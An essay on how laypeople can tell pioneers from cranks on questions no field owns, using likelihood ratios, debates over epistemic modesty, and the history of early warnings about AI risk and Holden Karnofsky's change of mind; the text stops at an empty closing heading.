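# Telling Pioneers on Neglected Questions from Cranks

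## Cranks, pioneers and questions that no field owns

People with no standing in a profession regularly announce major discoveries about its subject, or about subjects that no profession covers. Many of them are wrong and won't change their minds, but a few have seen something that everyone else missed. When the claim is about medicine or physics, a layperson can rely on doctors or physicists to judge it. When no profession covers the question, the layperson has to decide whether to take the outsider seriously based on what the outsider writes and does.

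### The terms

A *crank* is someone who holds a mistaken theory with great confidence and does not change their mind when competent people criticize it. A familiar example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who was convinced that vitamin C prevents the common cold, and many people still keep it at home for that purpose. Double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the vitamin, found no effect, as the biochemist Chris Miller recounts in Brandeis University's *An Epistemology of Scientific Crackpottery*. Pauling went on to promote vitamin C against cancer, heart disease and AIDS.

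People with strong credentials can still become cranks. Miller calls Pauling arguably the greatest chemist of the twentieth century. Miller also trained under Gilbert Ling, who ran a university laboratory and maintained that cell membranes do not exist. Cranks are sincere, unlike con men such as Woo-Suk Hwang, the South Korean cloning researcher who fabricated his stem-cell data.

A *pioneer* is someone outside any established field who raises a question that proves worth serious study, whether or not all their answers are right. In 2007 two hedge-fund analysts with no background in development economics founded GiveWell because they wanted to know which charities help people most per dollar and could not find out. GiveWell now employs researchers to work on that question, so its founders count as pioneers even if some of their early recommendations were poor.

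The charity question is also an *unowned question*, one that no expert community is responsible for answering. In his 2021 essay *AI Timelines*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky contrasts it with the questions academics ask. Development economists study what causes poverty and what reduces it, but this does not answer the donor's question. Similarly, political scientists study how governments and voters interact, but people who want to know who will win an election go to an election forecaster.

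Many neglected questions still belong to a field. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentions the idea of treating winter depression with far more artificial light than any published study had tried. Winter depression falls within psychiatry, and psychiatrists have the means to run the trial. The most famous stories of vindication also involve questions that a field owns. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who showed that a bacterium causes peptic ulcers, were physicians working on a medical question. Their colleagues resisted the claim, then checked it and accepted it. A pioneer on a question that no field owns has no such colleagues to convince, so these stories are a less reliable guide to outsiders than their popularity suggests.

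### Why deference needs a field

On most questions, it is sensible to believe the experts. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives everyday examples, such as whether to cut sugar from one's diet or whether to buy a beachfront house despite forecasts of rising seas. Very few people have the data and training to answer even one of these questions themselves.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that it can be rational to believe something without holding any of the evidence for it. Suppose an expert has good reasons to believe a claim, and a layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has them. The layperson is then justified in believing the claim, even if they can't repeat the expert's inquiry or follow it. Reading up on the subject and then overruling the expert would usually make the layperson's beliefs worse.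 The chain of trust can be long (a family doctor recommends a cardiologist, who relies on a trial), but it has to end with somebody who has done the inquiry. For Hardwig, an expert is someone who has inquired into the question in a sustained and systematic way that improves the odds of getting it right.

The argument for deference depends on there being an expert at the end of the chain. Hardwig wrote that if a layperson has no way of finding out who the experts are, "rational deference becomes impossible." He thought this was rare, because a layperson can usually find someone better informed who knows whom to ask. On a question that no field owns, those referrals tend to go in a circle. Karnofsky's example is the question of when AI will become powerful enough to transform society. Parts of it belong to AI research, neuroscience, growth economics, history and the philosophy of probability,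 and no job or credential covers the whole. Karnofsky compares relying only on AI researchers, who seem the natural experts, to relying on solar-energy or oil companies for forecasts of climate change. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the related point that a specialist in one type of algorithm can publish AI papers without being good at judging trends across the field.

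The best-informed person alive on a question that no field owns may still not be an expert on it. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who knows more truths about a subject than the great majority of people do and who also passes some absolute threshold, though a vague one. When almost everybody is confused about a subject, someone can know more than most people by avoiding a few common mistakes and still fall short of that threshold. So an outsider cannot claim deference just because they have thought about the question longest or nobody else has worked on it.

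Another response is to suspend judgment, as the philosopher Michael Huemer recommends when experts disagree. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* summarises his argument: if the specialists have failed to settle a question, it is probably very hard, and a layperson is even less likely to settle it. The argument depends on the specialists having tried. Where nobody has made a sustained attempt, the lack of an answer is much weaker evidence that the question is hard. But it is no evidence that a layperson would be good at answering it, and philosophers disagree about how far anyone in this position may trust their own reasoning.

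A layperson could also wait for a field to form. Karnofsky sympathizes somewhat with people who find the discussion of transformative AI too small and insular to trust, and who want to hear first from a few hundred experts who criticize each other's work. But he objects that anyone who always waits will never be among the first to act on something important. He was arguing for a hypothesis he already held, and a crank could make the same argument. Still, waiting does have this drawback, which gives a layperson a reason to attempt a judgment now.

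### Three things a judge may want to know

"Is this person a crank?" usually combines three questions. The first is whether the person is serious, meaning that they look for evidence, follow it and respond to competent criticism. The second is whether the question they raise deserves study. The third is whether their confident answer to it is true.

The answers can differ, as they do for Pauling. The question of whether a cheap vitamin prevents colds was well worth a few trials, but according to Miller, Pauling's answer was false. He was a serious chemist, but he showed little seriousness about vitamin C once the results were in. In ordinary science, careful people often study good questions and publish answers that later turn out to be wrong.

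Different decisions also call for different answers. Someone deciding whether to spend an evening reading an outsider's book mostly needs the first. A foundation deciding whether to pay for research needs the second, and can fund work on a question even if it thinks the outsider's answer is unlikely to be right. Anyone about to change a career or a law because of the answer needs the third.

A layperson can mostly observe how someone treats evidence and critics. A *marker* is an observable feature of a person's conduct or work that is more common among pioneers than among cranks, or the reverse. Publishing a correction after a critic finds an error might be one. Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002) reproduces the best-known list of markers for cranks, which the writer Martin Gardner drew up half a century earlier. Markers like these are weak evidence of whether the question is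 a good one, since a person who listens to criticism has probably dropped some bad questions. They are weaker evidence of whether the answer is true, because a scrupulous person can reason from thin evidence to a false conclusion, and the evidence on a question that no field owns is often thin.

### Weighing a marker

The more unevenly a marker is distributed between pioneers and cranks, the more it should change a judge's mind. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the share of pioneers who show the marker by the share of cranks who show it. Doctors use the same ratio to interpret diagnostic tests. A ratio above 1 is evidence that someone is a pioneer, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that they are a crank. A marker with a ratio of exactly 1 doesn't help tell them apart, even if it looks striking.

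Some striking features probably have a ratio close to 1. Miller describes the vindicated heretics of science as stubborn, passionate and sometimes egotistical, and says that colleagues dismissed and ridiculed them at first, all of which is also true of cranks. He also reports that a "Napoleonic, delusionary certainty" often appears in cranks' accounts of themselves and never in those of the heroes. Taken literally, "never" gives a ratio of zero, so a single instance would prove that someone is a crank. In the same interview, Miller says that no feature identifies a crank infallibly, which is the safer position, particularly because he chose his examples knowing how each story ended.

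Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for combining a marker with what the judge believed beforehand. In its odds form it reads:

odds after seeing the marker = odds before × likelihood ratio

In a group of 10 pioneers and 100 cranks, the odds that an outsider picked at random is a pioneer are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of the pioneers and 15 percent of the cranks publish a correction when a critic shows them an error. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 15, or 4, so an outsider who publishes a correction has odds of 4 to 10 of being a pioneer, a probability of about 29 percent. Counting people gives the same result, since 6 pioneers and 15 cranks publish corrections, and 6 out of 21 is about 29 percent.

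The marker has made the outsider three times as likely to be a pioneer, but the outsider is still more likely to be a crank. Failing to publish a correction is also evidence. Forty percent of pioneers and 85 percent of cranks fail to publish one, a ratio of about 0.47, which lowers the odds that the outsider is a pioneer to roughly 1 to 21.

A judge can multiply the odds by the ratio for a second marker in the same way. A ratio of 3 would raise the odds from 4:10 to 12:10, just over even. This is valid only if, within each group, people who show the first marker are no more likely to show the second. Publishing corrections and thanking critics by name probably go together, so a judge who gives full weight to both is counting much of the same evidence twice. The starting odds matter at least as much. If there were 1,000 cranks for every pioneer, the same two markers would give the outsider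 only about a 1 percent chance of being a pioneer.

The calculation treats everyone as either a pioneer or a crank, but many outsiders are reasonable and merely mistaken. Others are both pioneer and crank, since a person can raise a question that deserves study and then cling to a false answer. The inputs involve so much guesswork that the result is imprecise, and the calculation is best used to keep the weight given to each marker roughly in proportion.

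### A test case: the early warnings about AI

The people who warned, before about 2015, that AI might end in catastrophe are a good test case. They wrote a great deal over decades, and most of them worked outside academic AI research.

- 1965. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, he argued, so it could build a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.
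- 1993. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and named human extinction as one possible result.
- 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer then about twenty years old, founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It set out to build a safe advanced AI itself, and later turned to the dangers such a system would pose, as Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recounts.
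- 2014. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published the book *Superintelligence*, which brought these arguments to a wide audience. Bostrom had already listed machine intelligence among the threats to humanity's future in *Existential Risks* (2002).

They all claimed, roughly, that people will probably learn to build machines far more intelligent than themselves, possibly within decades, and that such machines might then improve very quickly. They thought the result could be a catastrophe as bad as extinction unless somebody first solves the *value alignment problem*, the problem of making a very capable AI system pursue aims that match human values.

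They drew different conclusions from it. Good opens his paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent it or safely confine it. The Singularity Institute hoped at first that the right design would make it friendly. Even sympathetic readers could find the institute's position unclear. *Other Existential Risks*, a critical post on a discussion forum, complained that the institute's claims were ambiguous and asked it for a more detailed public statement.

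In a passage that Burden quotes, the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or beyond it. Rees himself took threats to civilisation seriously and wrote *Our Final Century* about them. His verdict mixes the three questions. A reader could think that Vinge is a serious person and that research on the value alignment problem is worth funding, without trusting the dates.

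## Whether a rule that frees the pioneer also frees the crank

Anyone working on an unowned question needs to know when they may trust their own reasoning instead of deferring to experts. A rule for deciding this is a *license for independent judgment*. A simple version would let people think through any question that no competent field has examined and believe what they conclude. Someone worried about AI in 2005 could have cited that rule, but so could someone who had become certain, after years of private calculation, that a numerical cycle fixes the dates of all future wars.

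### The objection

The case against such licenses goes like this:

1. On a question that no field owns, the person who wants the license has to decide whether they qualify for it.
2. Cranks usually believe that they qualify. They think that no competent field exists, or that bad incentives have corrupted the one that does.
3. So a rule that lets pioneers trust their own reasoning also lets cranks trust theirs.
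4. There are many more cranks than pioneers.
5. A crank who trusts their own reasoning ends up further from the truth than one who defers or stays unsure.
6. Therefore, if everyone who thinks they qualify follows the rule, people's beliefs become less accurate on average.

Suppose everyone in the invented group of 10 pioneers and 100 cranks starts out 50 percent confident. The license then makes them all certain. The pioneers are right, so they gain as much accuracy as they could, while the cranks are wrong and lose as much as they could.

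This arithmetic assumes that the cranks would have stayed unsure without the license. But competent critics do not persuade cranks, and Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book about when individuals can do better than institutions, argues that people determined to go astray will reject a rule that tells them to defer. Suppose that 90 of the 100 cranks would ignore such a rule, and that 8 of the 10 pioneers, being more conscientious, would obey it. Replacing it with the license then changes the behavior of 10 cranks and 8 pioneers, a much more even ratio. These figures are invented too, but they show that the objection depends on how many cranks and pioneers would have obeyed the rule to defer.

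### When outsiders can beat an institution

The book starts with the stock market, where firms pay thousands of capable people to look for mispriced shares. Anyone who finds one can profit by trading on it, which also corrects the price, so an amateur who thinks they have spotted a bargain that all these people missed is probably wrong. The Bank of Japan's governors, by contrast, earned no bonus when the economy grew, and nobody outside the Bank could get rich by fixing its policy, so a mistake there could last for years.

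Yudkowsky thought that the Bank was creating too little money. A friend asked how somebody outside economics could know that. Less than a month later, the Bank's new leadership set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real output, which had been shrinking, then grew by 2.3 percent.

A single growth figure can't show how much the policy contributed. The case is also weak evidence about unowned questions, because Yudkowsky had not worked out the criticism alone. Economists such as Scott Sumner had been making it, as had Nobel laureates. *Living in an inadequate world*, a later chapter of the book, compares siding with an expert in an existing dispute to picking which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometer race. Making an original contribution to a healthy field is more like winning the race yourself. On an unowned question, there may be no experts to choose between.

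According to Aaronson, who admired the book, its rule is that contrarians usually fail when they compete in an open market for something many others want, such as money or fame, but have a better chance where bad incentives stop insiders from acting on what they know. So a blogger could well be right about the Bank of Japan, but probably not about the price of IBM shares.

If nobody studies a question, there are no insiders with suppressed knowledge, so the argument has to take another form. *Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) presents that form in an imagined conversation set in 2010. A passer-by named Maude argues that if the value alignment problem were so important, more people would be working on it. The alternative, in her view, is that "a lone crank" noticed what a whole field had missed. The reply is that no grantmaker loses pay when an important problem goes unfunded, so the lack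 of funding is poor evidence that the problem is unimportant.

This is a good answer to Maude, but a crank could also give it. It removes a reason to doubt the outsider without giving a reason to believe them. If nobody earns a living by studying the question, then nobody is paid to check the outsider's answer for mistakes.

### Whether misuse refutes a rule

Yudkowsky also answers the objection directly, by arguing that people can misuse any rule. Programmers have a saying, Flon's law, that no programming language will ever make it even slightly difficult to write bad code. Yudkowsky argues that a determined crackpot can likewise twist any advice written in ordinary words, and that trying to make advice crackpot-proof will not make it good.

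The book illustrates this with dreams. Suppose people are dreaming in a third of the moments when they think they are awake. Someone who considered only the fact that they think they are awake would have to conclude that they have a one-in-three chance of dreaming now. People who really are awake can do better by using everything else they see and remember, even though a dreamer might claim to be doing the same.

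A rule can be sound for people who are able to follow it, even if others misapply it. Similarly, people who are awake can know that they are, even though dreamers can wrongly believe they are awake. But waking life supplies much evidence that dreams lack, whereas a pioneer on a neglected question may have only slightly better evidence than a crank. The crank's argument may also feel just as convincing to the crank. A useful rule would have to require some evidence of good judgment.

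In the dialogue *Hero Licensing*, a character named Yudkowsky is writing a Harry Potter story and gives it a 10 percent chance of a huge success, such as becoming the most reviewed of more than 500,000 on its site. A skeptic called Pat says 0.1 percent. To show that he can judge probabilities, Yudkowsky cites a test in which he gave ranges for ten quantities, each meant to have a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. Nine of them did. A perfectly calibrated person gets exactly nine out of ten about 39 percent of the time, while an overconfident person whose ranges contain the truth only 70 percent of the time does so about 12 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 3, which is some evidence that he is well calibrated, but not much. The story did become the most reviewed on the site, but the real Yudkowsky already knew that when he wrote most of the dialogue in 2014.

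Yudkowsky acknowledges that his own approach goes wrong when sloppy reasoners use it, because they can always find some reason to call an institution broken. "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it," he warns in *Living in an inadequate world*. He made this mistake himself after reading attacks on string theory, when he bet $25 at even odds that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, and lost.

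One precaution the chapter suggests is to test the diagnosis. When American hospitals kept giving some babies an intravenous food that damaged their livers, some parents drove for hours every month to buy a safer product from a hospital in Boston. This is evidence against the cynical explanation that the practice continued because parents don't really care about their babies. Another precaution is to keep count. Yudkowsky thinks that most people will have at most two chances in a lifetime to improve substantially on what their civilization knows, even with years of work, and that anyone who claims more than ten is a crackpot.

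### The case for modesty

*Epistemic modesty* is the view that people should give their own reasoning little extra weight against the judgment of experts or peers. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues for a strong version. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's arguments. Adam thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40 percent. An onlooker who knows only this has no reason to favor either and should say 60 percent. Lewis argues that Adam should say 60 percent too, because his estimate isn't more accurate just because it's his own.

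Averaging also cancels errors. If people's errors are independent and don't lean the same way, the average of *n* opinions has a typical error 1/√*n* times as large as one person's, or a tenth as large with a hundred people. Lewis therefore gives his own opinion no more weight than that of any equally capable person, and lets a large body of experts outweigh it almost completely.

Experts can be biased, but Lewis asks anyone who dismisses them on those grounds, "How are you better?" Someone who shows that ideology distorts economics still has to show that it doesn't distort their own amateur economics, and the economists will still know more. Even if every academic on a subject were useless, there might be thoughtful people outside the universities who deserve deference.

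Sometimes there are no other opinions to average with one's own. Lewis once estimated how much illness and early death a doctor prevents over a career, a question that almost no one else had studied. For such cases, he advises imagining many equally reasonable people looking into the question and asking whether they would agree. Doing this made Lewis less confident, because he knew that reasonable people often distrust the kind of statistical method he had used. But the person who holds the theory also imagines the people judging it, so a crank can easily imagine that they agree with him.

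The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2017), defends modesty because it prevents mistakes. His father used to leave time-share sales presentations convinced he should buy one. The family would remind him that everyone who bought a time-share regretted it, and he would decide not to buy, though he still found the pitch convincing. Yudkowsky had written that he would take modesty seriously if he saw its followers outperform other people and accomplish great things. Alexander thinks this is the wrong test, since modesty is meant to stop people from harming themselves. He compares Yudkowsky's advice to a book that tells readers they are great at investing and should therefore buy lots of stocks, in a package marked "Deliver only to Warren Buffett."

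Alexander's father also shows a gap in the argument that people who need modesty will ignore it. He was a reasonable man about to make a mistake, and he listened. Permission to trust his own reasoning would have left him worse off, and there are probably far more people like him than pioneers.

Modesty can also be misused, because somebody has to decide whose opinions count. Lewis imagines a person in the early 1940s asking whether vastly more powerful explosives were possible. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 10 percent, although most people are believers. He discounts most of them because they did not reach their belief independently, and he discounts philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter that field. These adjustments are sensible,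 but he used his own judgment to make them. Yudkowsky points out that a believer could equally decide that the real experts are their own priests. Lewis also admits that few epistemologists share his strong view, so by his own rule he should doubt it, but he makes an exception for modesty itself.

A crank can therefore misuse either rule, so the possibility of misuse alone does not favor one over the other. The amount of harm matters more, and it depends on what each rule permits.

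### Investigating, believing and acting

A license for independent judgment could permit any of the following:

- **Investigating.** People may spend their own time on a question and publish what they find.
- **Believing.** They may be confident in their answer even if almost everyone else doubts it.
- **Acting on others' behalf.** They may spend other people's money, expose them to risk or change the rules they live under.

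A crank who investigates mostly wastes their own time, while everyone can use what a pioneer discovers, so letting both investigate may be worthwhile even with a hundred cranks for every pioneer. Lewis accepts this. He is happy for people to pursue a theory they think is probably wrong, because nobody would find anything new if everybody deferred. They can separately track how likely the theory looks to them and how likely they think it is after taking other people's opinions into account.

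Publishing the first of these is usually more helpful. A commenter on Lewis's essay gives the example of people who guess a cow's weight in turn, each mixing their own observation with the average of the earlier guesses. If the first guess is 50 kilograms too high, a second person who judges the weight perfectly but bases 90 percent of their guess on the first will still guess 45 kilograms too high. In the commenter's simulations, the more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight.

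The objection is about accuracy, so it has most force against confident belief. Lewis thinks even contrarians with a good record are right more often than chance but wrong more often than not. Aaronson sounds more generous. When a commenter complained that Yudkowsky never suspects himself of bias, Aaronson replied that someone with this trait can be worth listening to if they are right in a few cases, especially if one can predict which topics they will be right about. Both may be correct, because a person can be well worth reading and still usually wrong. The commenter's "never" was also too strong. Besides the Higgs bet, *Inadequate Equilibria* mentions a bet that Yudkowsky lost because AI improved faster on certain measures than he had expected.

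*Hero Licensing* tends to blur the distinction between trying something and being confident about it. Yudkowsky's character complains that Pat is "demanding to see my hero license", meaning proof of enough status to attempt something ambitious. But Pat says that writing decent fan fiction for fun would be fine, and objects to the 10 percent estimate. In practice, though, trying and confidence are hard to separate. Few people will give years to an idea they think has one chance in a thousand, and Lewis suspects groundbreaking researchers may generally have to be overconfident.

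The conditions should be strictest for people acting on others' behalf. One commenter on *Hero Licensing* thinks that people owe nobody a justification for trying something that might fail, as long as they aren't conning anyone out of resources. Another replies that they do need to answer when a potential investor or philanthropist asks. Lewis quotes Sumner, the economist whom Yudkowsky trusted over the Bank of Japan, on the same distinction. Sumner thinks that economists like him should keep arguing for their own models, but should carry out the consensus policy if made dictator.

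The early warnings about AI involved investigating an idea, believing it and acting on it. Good and Vinge needed no special permission to write papers, but confidence in Vinge's dates required more support. The Singularity Institute's original plan to build an advanced AI required the most, because if such a machine was as dangerous as the institute later argued, a mistake would have harmed people who had never heard of the project. A reader in 2000 could reasonably have favored research on the value alignment problem while opposing that plan. Interest in the problem has grown considerably since 2015, which suggests that it was worth investigating, but not that anyone should have trusted the institute to build the machine.

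### Conditions that other people can check

The objection assumes that applicants decide for themselves whether they qualify for the license. It is much weaker if somebody else decides, using evidence that does not depend on the applicant's word.

Only the believer can check some conditions, such as whether theyweighed the counterarguments fairly. In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky's character admits that his estimate rests on private information, because he knows the book he is trying to write. Pat answers that valid evidence should be communicable. A writer can know things about an unfinished book that nobody else does, but strangers have no reason to rely on that knowledge, because a deluded writer would also claim to have such knowledge.

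Anyone can check the other conditions from the public record, by looking for expert work on the question, reading the outsider's replies to critics, or counting how many sciences the outsider claims to have overturned. Maude eventually suggests that grantmakers had looked carefully into the value alignment problem and decided to leave it for later. Yudkowsky's character asks where their papers and analyses are, which a bystander could have checked without trusting either speaker.

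Foundations, voters and governments that insist on checks like these don't need to consider whether an outsider feels qualified. Public checks therefore answer much of the objection when the outsider needs other people's money or consent, but they do little about someone who can put others at risk without asking.

The foundation still has to trust its own judgment about which checks matter. Alexander notes that this kind of doubt can go on forever, because people who may overrule an institution only under certain conditions also need a reason to trust their opinion about whether those conditions hold. Public checks limit the problem because other people can repeat them, including people who would prefer a different result.

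### Judging oneself

People learn much less when they apply the same markers to themselves. Publishing a correction had a likelihood ratio of 4 in the earlier example. Suppose people instead ask themselves whether they respond well to criticism, and 60 percent of pioneers and 55 percent of cranks say yes. The ratio is then about 1.1, so a yes barely changes starting odds of 1 to 10.

Alexander describes something similar in conversations about politics. People readily agree that the media are biased and that most voters have a skewed view of the world. When he suggests they should therefore be less certain of their own politics, they reply that they are an exception because they get their facts from a site that uses real statistics.

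Everyone has to rely on their own standards of reasoning to some extent. According to the philosopher Daoust, many epistemologists think it is incoherent to keep using standards while believing that better ones are available. On that view, anyone who keeps their standards has to regard them as among the best they could use. This applies to cranks as much as to pioneers, so a high opinion of one's own standards is not evidence of being a pioneer.

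Actual results are more informative. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky describes disagreeing with a colleague, Anna Salamon, about how to teach people to give up on failing projects. Salamon wanted to improvise a class with volunteers and see what happened. Yudkowsky insisted on a carefully written script, which took a couple of months to write and failed when an experienced group leader tried it. Salamon had heard all his reasons beforehand and still disagreed, so he concluded that he was no better than she was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly. He became slower to disagree with her. He could learn this because a class can be tested quickly. Someone convinced in 2005 that advanced AI would end in catastrophe had no such test, and could do little better than ask capable critics to look for mistakes.

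## Finding out whether experts rejected the claim or never examined it

An outsider who claims a license for independent judgment is claiming, among other things, that no competent field has dealt with the question. A judge can check this before looking at the outsider's character or record. Often the judge starts with only someone's remark that no expert agrees with the outsider. The remark may well be true, either because experts examined the claim and rejected it or because they never examined it.

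### What a lack of agreement can mean

In *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* (2015), Scott Alexander recalls that when he first became interested in the dangers of AI, around 2007, people told him that no legitimate AI expert was seriously worried. He checked, and this was mostly true. But he also found no experts who had considered the danger and decided not to worry. They thought of it as outside their area and worked on other things. Experts don't worry that vaccines cause autism either, but Alexander writes that all of them have an opinion on that question, which is that vaccines don't.

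Experts may also know a good objection but never publish it because they think the claim is too silly to spend a few hours rebutting. To an outsider, this looks almost the same as never having thought about the claim.

| Why no expert agrees | What a literature search finds | What specialists say when asked |
|---|---|---|
| They examined the claim and rejected it | Papers or books that rebut it | The same objection, usually with a reference |
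| They rejected it privately | Little or nothing | A specific objection that several of them share |
| They never considered it | Little or nothing, or work on neighboring questions | Surprise, a shrug, or assorted objections that they seem to be inventing on the spot |

A search will usually uncover a public rejection. To tell a private rejection from neglect, somebody has to talk to specialists.

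Researchers also neglect questions that clearly belong to their own field, as with very bright light for winter depression. Alexander wondered whether the nutrient choline might help people with bipolar disorder. He found a very small 1996 study that reported excellent results in patients whose moods change rapidly. Other papers had cited it about 110 times, but nobody had followed it up.

### How to check

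The search for published refutations should include old ones. Someone looking into the AI warnings in 2007 could have found one from 1960. In May of that year, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that a machine built to win a war game might win a nominal victory at the cost of everything the country cared about, if the rules for winning did not match what people wanted (*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, 1960). In September, the computer scientist Arthur Samuel published a refutation in the same journal. His main point was that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*).

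A judge would have needed to read both papers, because Samuel's refutation largely fails to address Wiener's warning. The problem Wiener describes lies in the instructions a machine follows, so the machine needs no will of its own. Samuel's argument works better against people who fear that machines will develop desires.

The next step is to ask specialists, and it matters which ones. Alexander pictures a field as a pyramid. From top to bottom, it contains specialist researchers, researchers in the wider field, guideline writers, practitioners and journalists, and the public. He thinks that in the 1990s researchers treated the idea that depression is a lack of serotonin as one partial theory, while many prescribing psychiatrists and journalists were less careful. So if a family doctor has never heard of a claim, that is weak evidence that researchers haven't.

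Specialists also need a precise claim to argue against. When Karnofsky and his colleagues first took their ideas about transformative AI to AI researchers and economists, they couldn't state the ideas concretely enough to give anyone a fair chance of refuting them. They had to write technical reports first. Once the claim is precise, the judge should ask for the specialist's counterargument, because a specialist who is asked only "Do you agree?" may guess.

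Ten conversations with specialists can nearly rule out a strong objection that is common knowledge in their field, but they could easily miss one that only a few people know. If half the specialists know an objection and would mention it if asked, the chance that ten picked at random all fail to mention it is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If only one in five knows it, the chance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Ten specialists who are all friends of the same person are less informative than ten picked at random, because they have probably all heard the same things.

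If several specialists independently give the same objection, they have probably rejected the claim for a reason, and the judge should take that reason seriously. Differing objections are harder to interpret, because a bad claim can have several flaws. The judge can show each specialist's objection to the others and see whether they accept it.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, made a comparison of this kind without interviewing anyone, using language models to extract the arguments about AI risk that guests had made on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. On the danger of extinction, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the current state of the technology, but not about how fast it would improve or whether people could recover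 from its failures. If AI researchers had settled the matter with evidence, the optimists could have pointed to that evidence. However, podcast guests aren't a fair sample of a field, and recent interviews can't show what researchers thought before 2015.

The last check is to split the claim into parts and ask which established result, if any, would have to be false for each part to be right. If a part contradicts an established field, the outsider has no license to overrule the experts on it. Someone might claim, for example, that vaccines cause autism and that no profession weighs up all the things parents should worry about. The second statement may be right, but epidemiologists have tested the first and rejected it.

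Karnofsky checked whether his forecasts of transformative AI, which draw on neuroscience, economics and other fields, conflicted with what experts in those fields believe. Some outside reviewers disagreed significantly with his organization's reports, but he found no point where the reports contradicted a clear expert consensus. He was judging reviews of his own side's work, so his conclusion counts for less than a neutral person's would. A claim that doesn't conflict with established fields may also still be unlikely.

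### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky guessed at why AI experts were silent, and later decided his guess was wrong. He explains this in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and, at more length, in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organization that grew out of GiveWell.

He first heard about the value alignment problem in 2007, from people who followed the Singularity Institute. He could see the logic, since very powerful AI seemed possible and he knew of no reason to assume it would share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge, so he went mostly by how few people with relevant-looking expertise endorsed the institute. He assumed that more important topics were more likely to have a community of experts, and that experts who kept quiet about the institute's ideas had strong objections they weren't bothering to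 explain. His 2010 GiveWell post, *Singularity Summit*, is broadly consistent with these recollections. In it he calls the risks of AI worth serious discussion, regrets that many people "laugh off" the subject, and advises donors that the institute is not a strong opportunity.

In 2011 Karnofsky began looking for the missing objection, and he thought he might have found it in the difference between tools and agents. A tool, such as software that suggests a driving route, gives answers for a person to act on, while an agent acts on its own to achieve a goal. If future AI systems were tools, they would have no goals, so it would matter much less whether AI goals matched human values. Karnofsky asked the institute's supporters why agents were likely and found their explanations poor. Friends in technical fields often found the tool idea intuitive. He published it in 2012 as part of a long critique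 of the institute and guessed that something like it explained the experts' silence.

In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's topics, or reluctant to discuss them "for fear of appearing unserious", and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. In January 2014 his organization began a brief investigation and spoke to a few AI researchers. By June he was leaning toward the view that the field's inactivity did not come from good grounds for confidence, and that action might well be useful.

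Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then provided a better test. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful, so he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. If they had a decisive objection they hadn't shared, a widely discussed book gave them a good reason to share it. The book got a lot of favorable attention, and he found the published criticisms unconvincing. He saw no AI researcher use the distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, who therefore couldn't have already rejected them. Reports from a conference in early 2015 settled the matter for him.

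The tool argument had also become weaker on its merits. Karnofsky had been learning about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more reward. He thought that such methods might make an agent easier to build than a tool, and that people might find it very hard to see how the resulting system worked.

He concluded that no mainstream field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. The subject combined technical and social questions, did not bear on any recognizable near-term problem, and did not belong to any particular branch of computer science. He decided to give less weight to missing endorsements in future, and to require less evidence before concluding that experts had simply not engaged with an idea.

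Karnofsky's evidence was informal. Much of it came through friends, and he judged the criticisms of the book himself, although he had earlier felt unqualified to judge the institute's arguments. He was also growing closer to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worried about AI, and he shared a house with one of them. He thinks his changing social circle mattered only a little, and says he isn't certain he was right to change his mind. The best evidence is the book's reception, because his old view implied a definite prediction about it that proved wrong.

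### What researchers said when someone asked them

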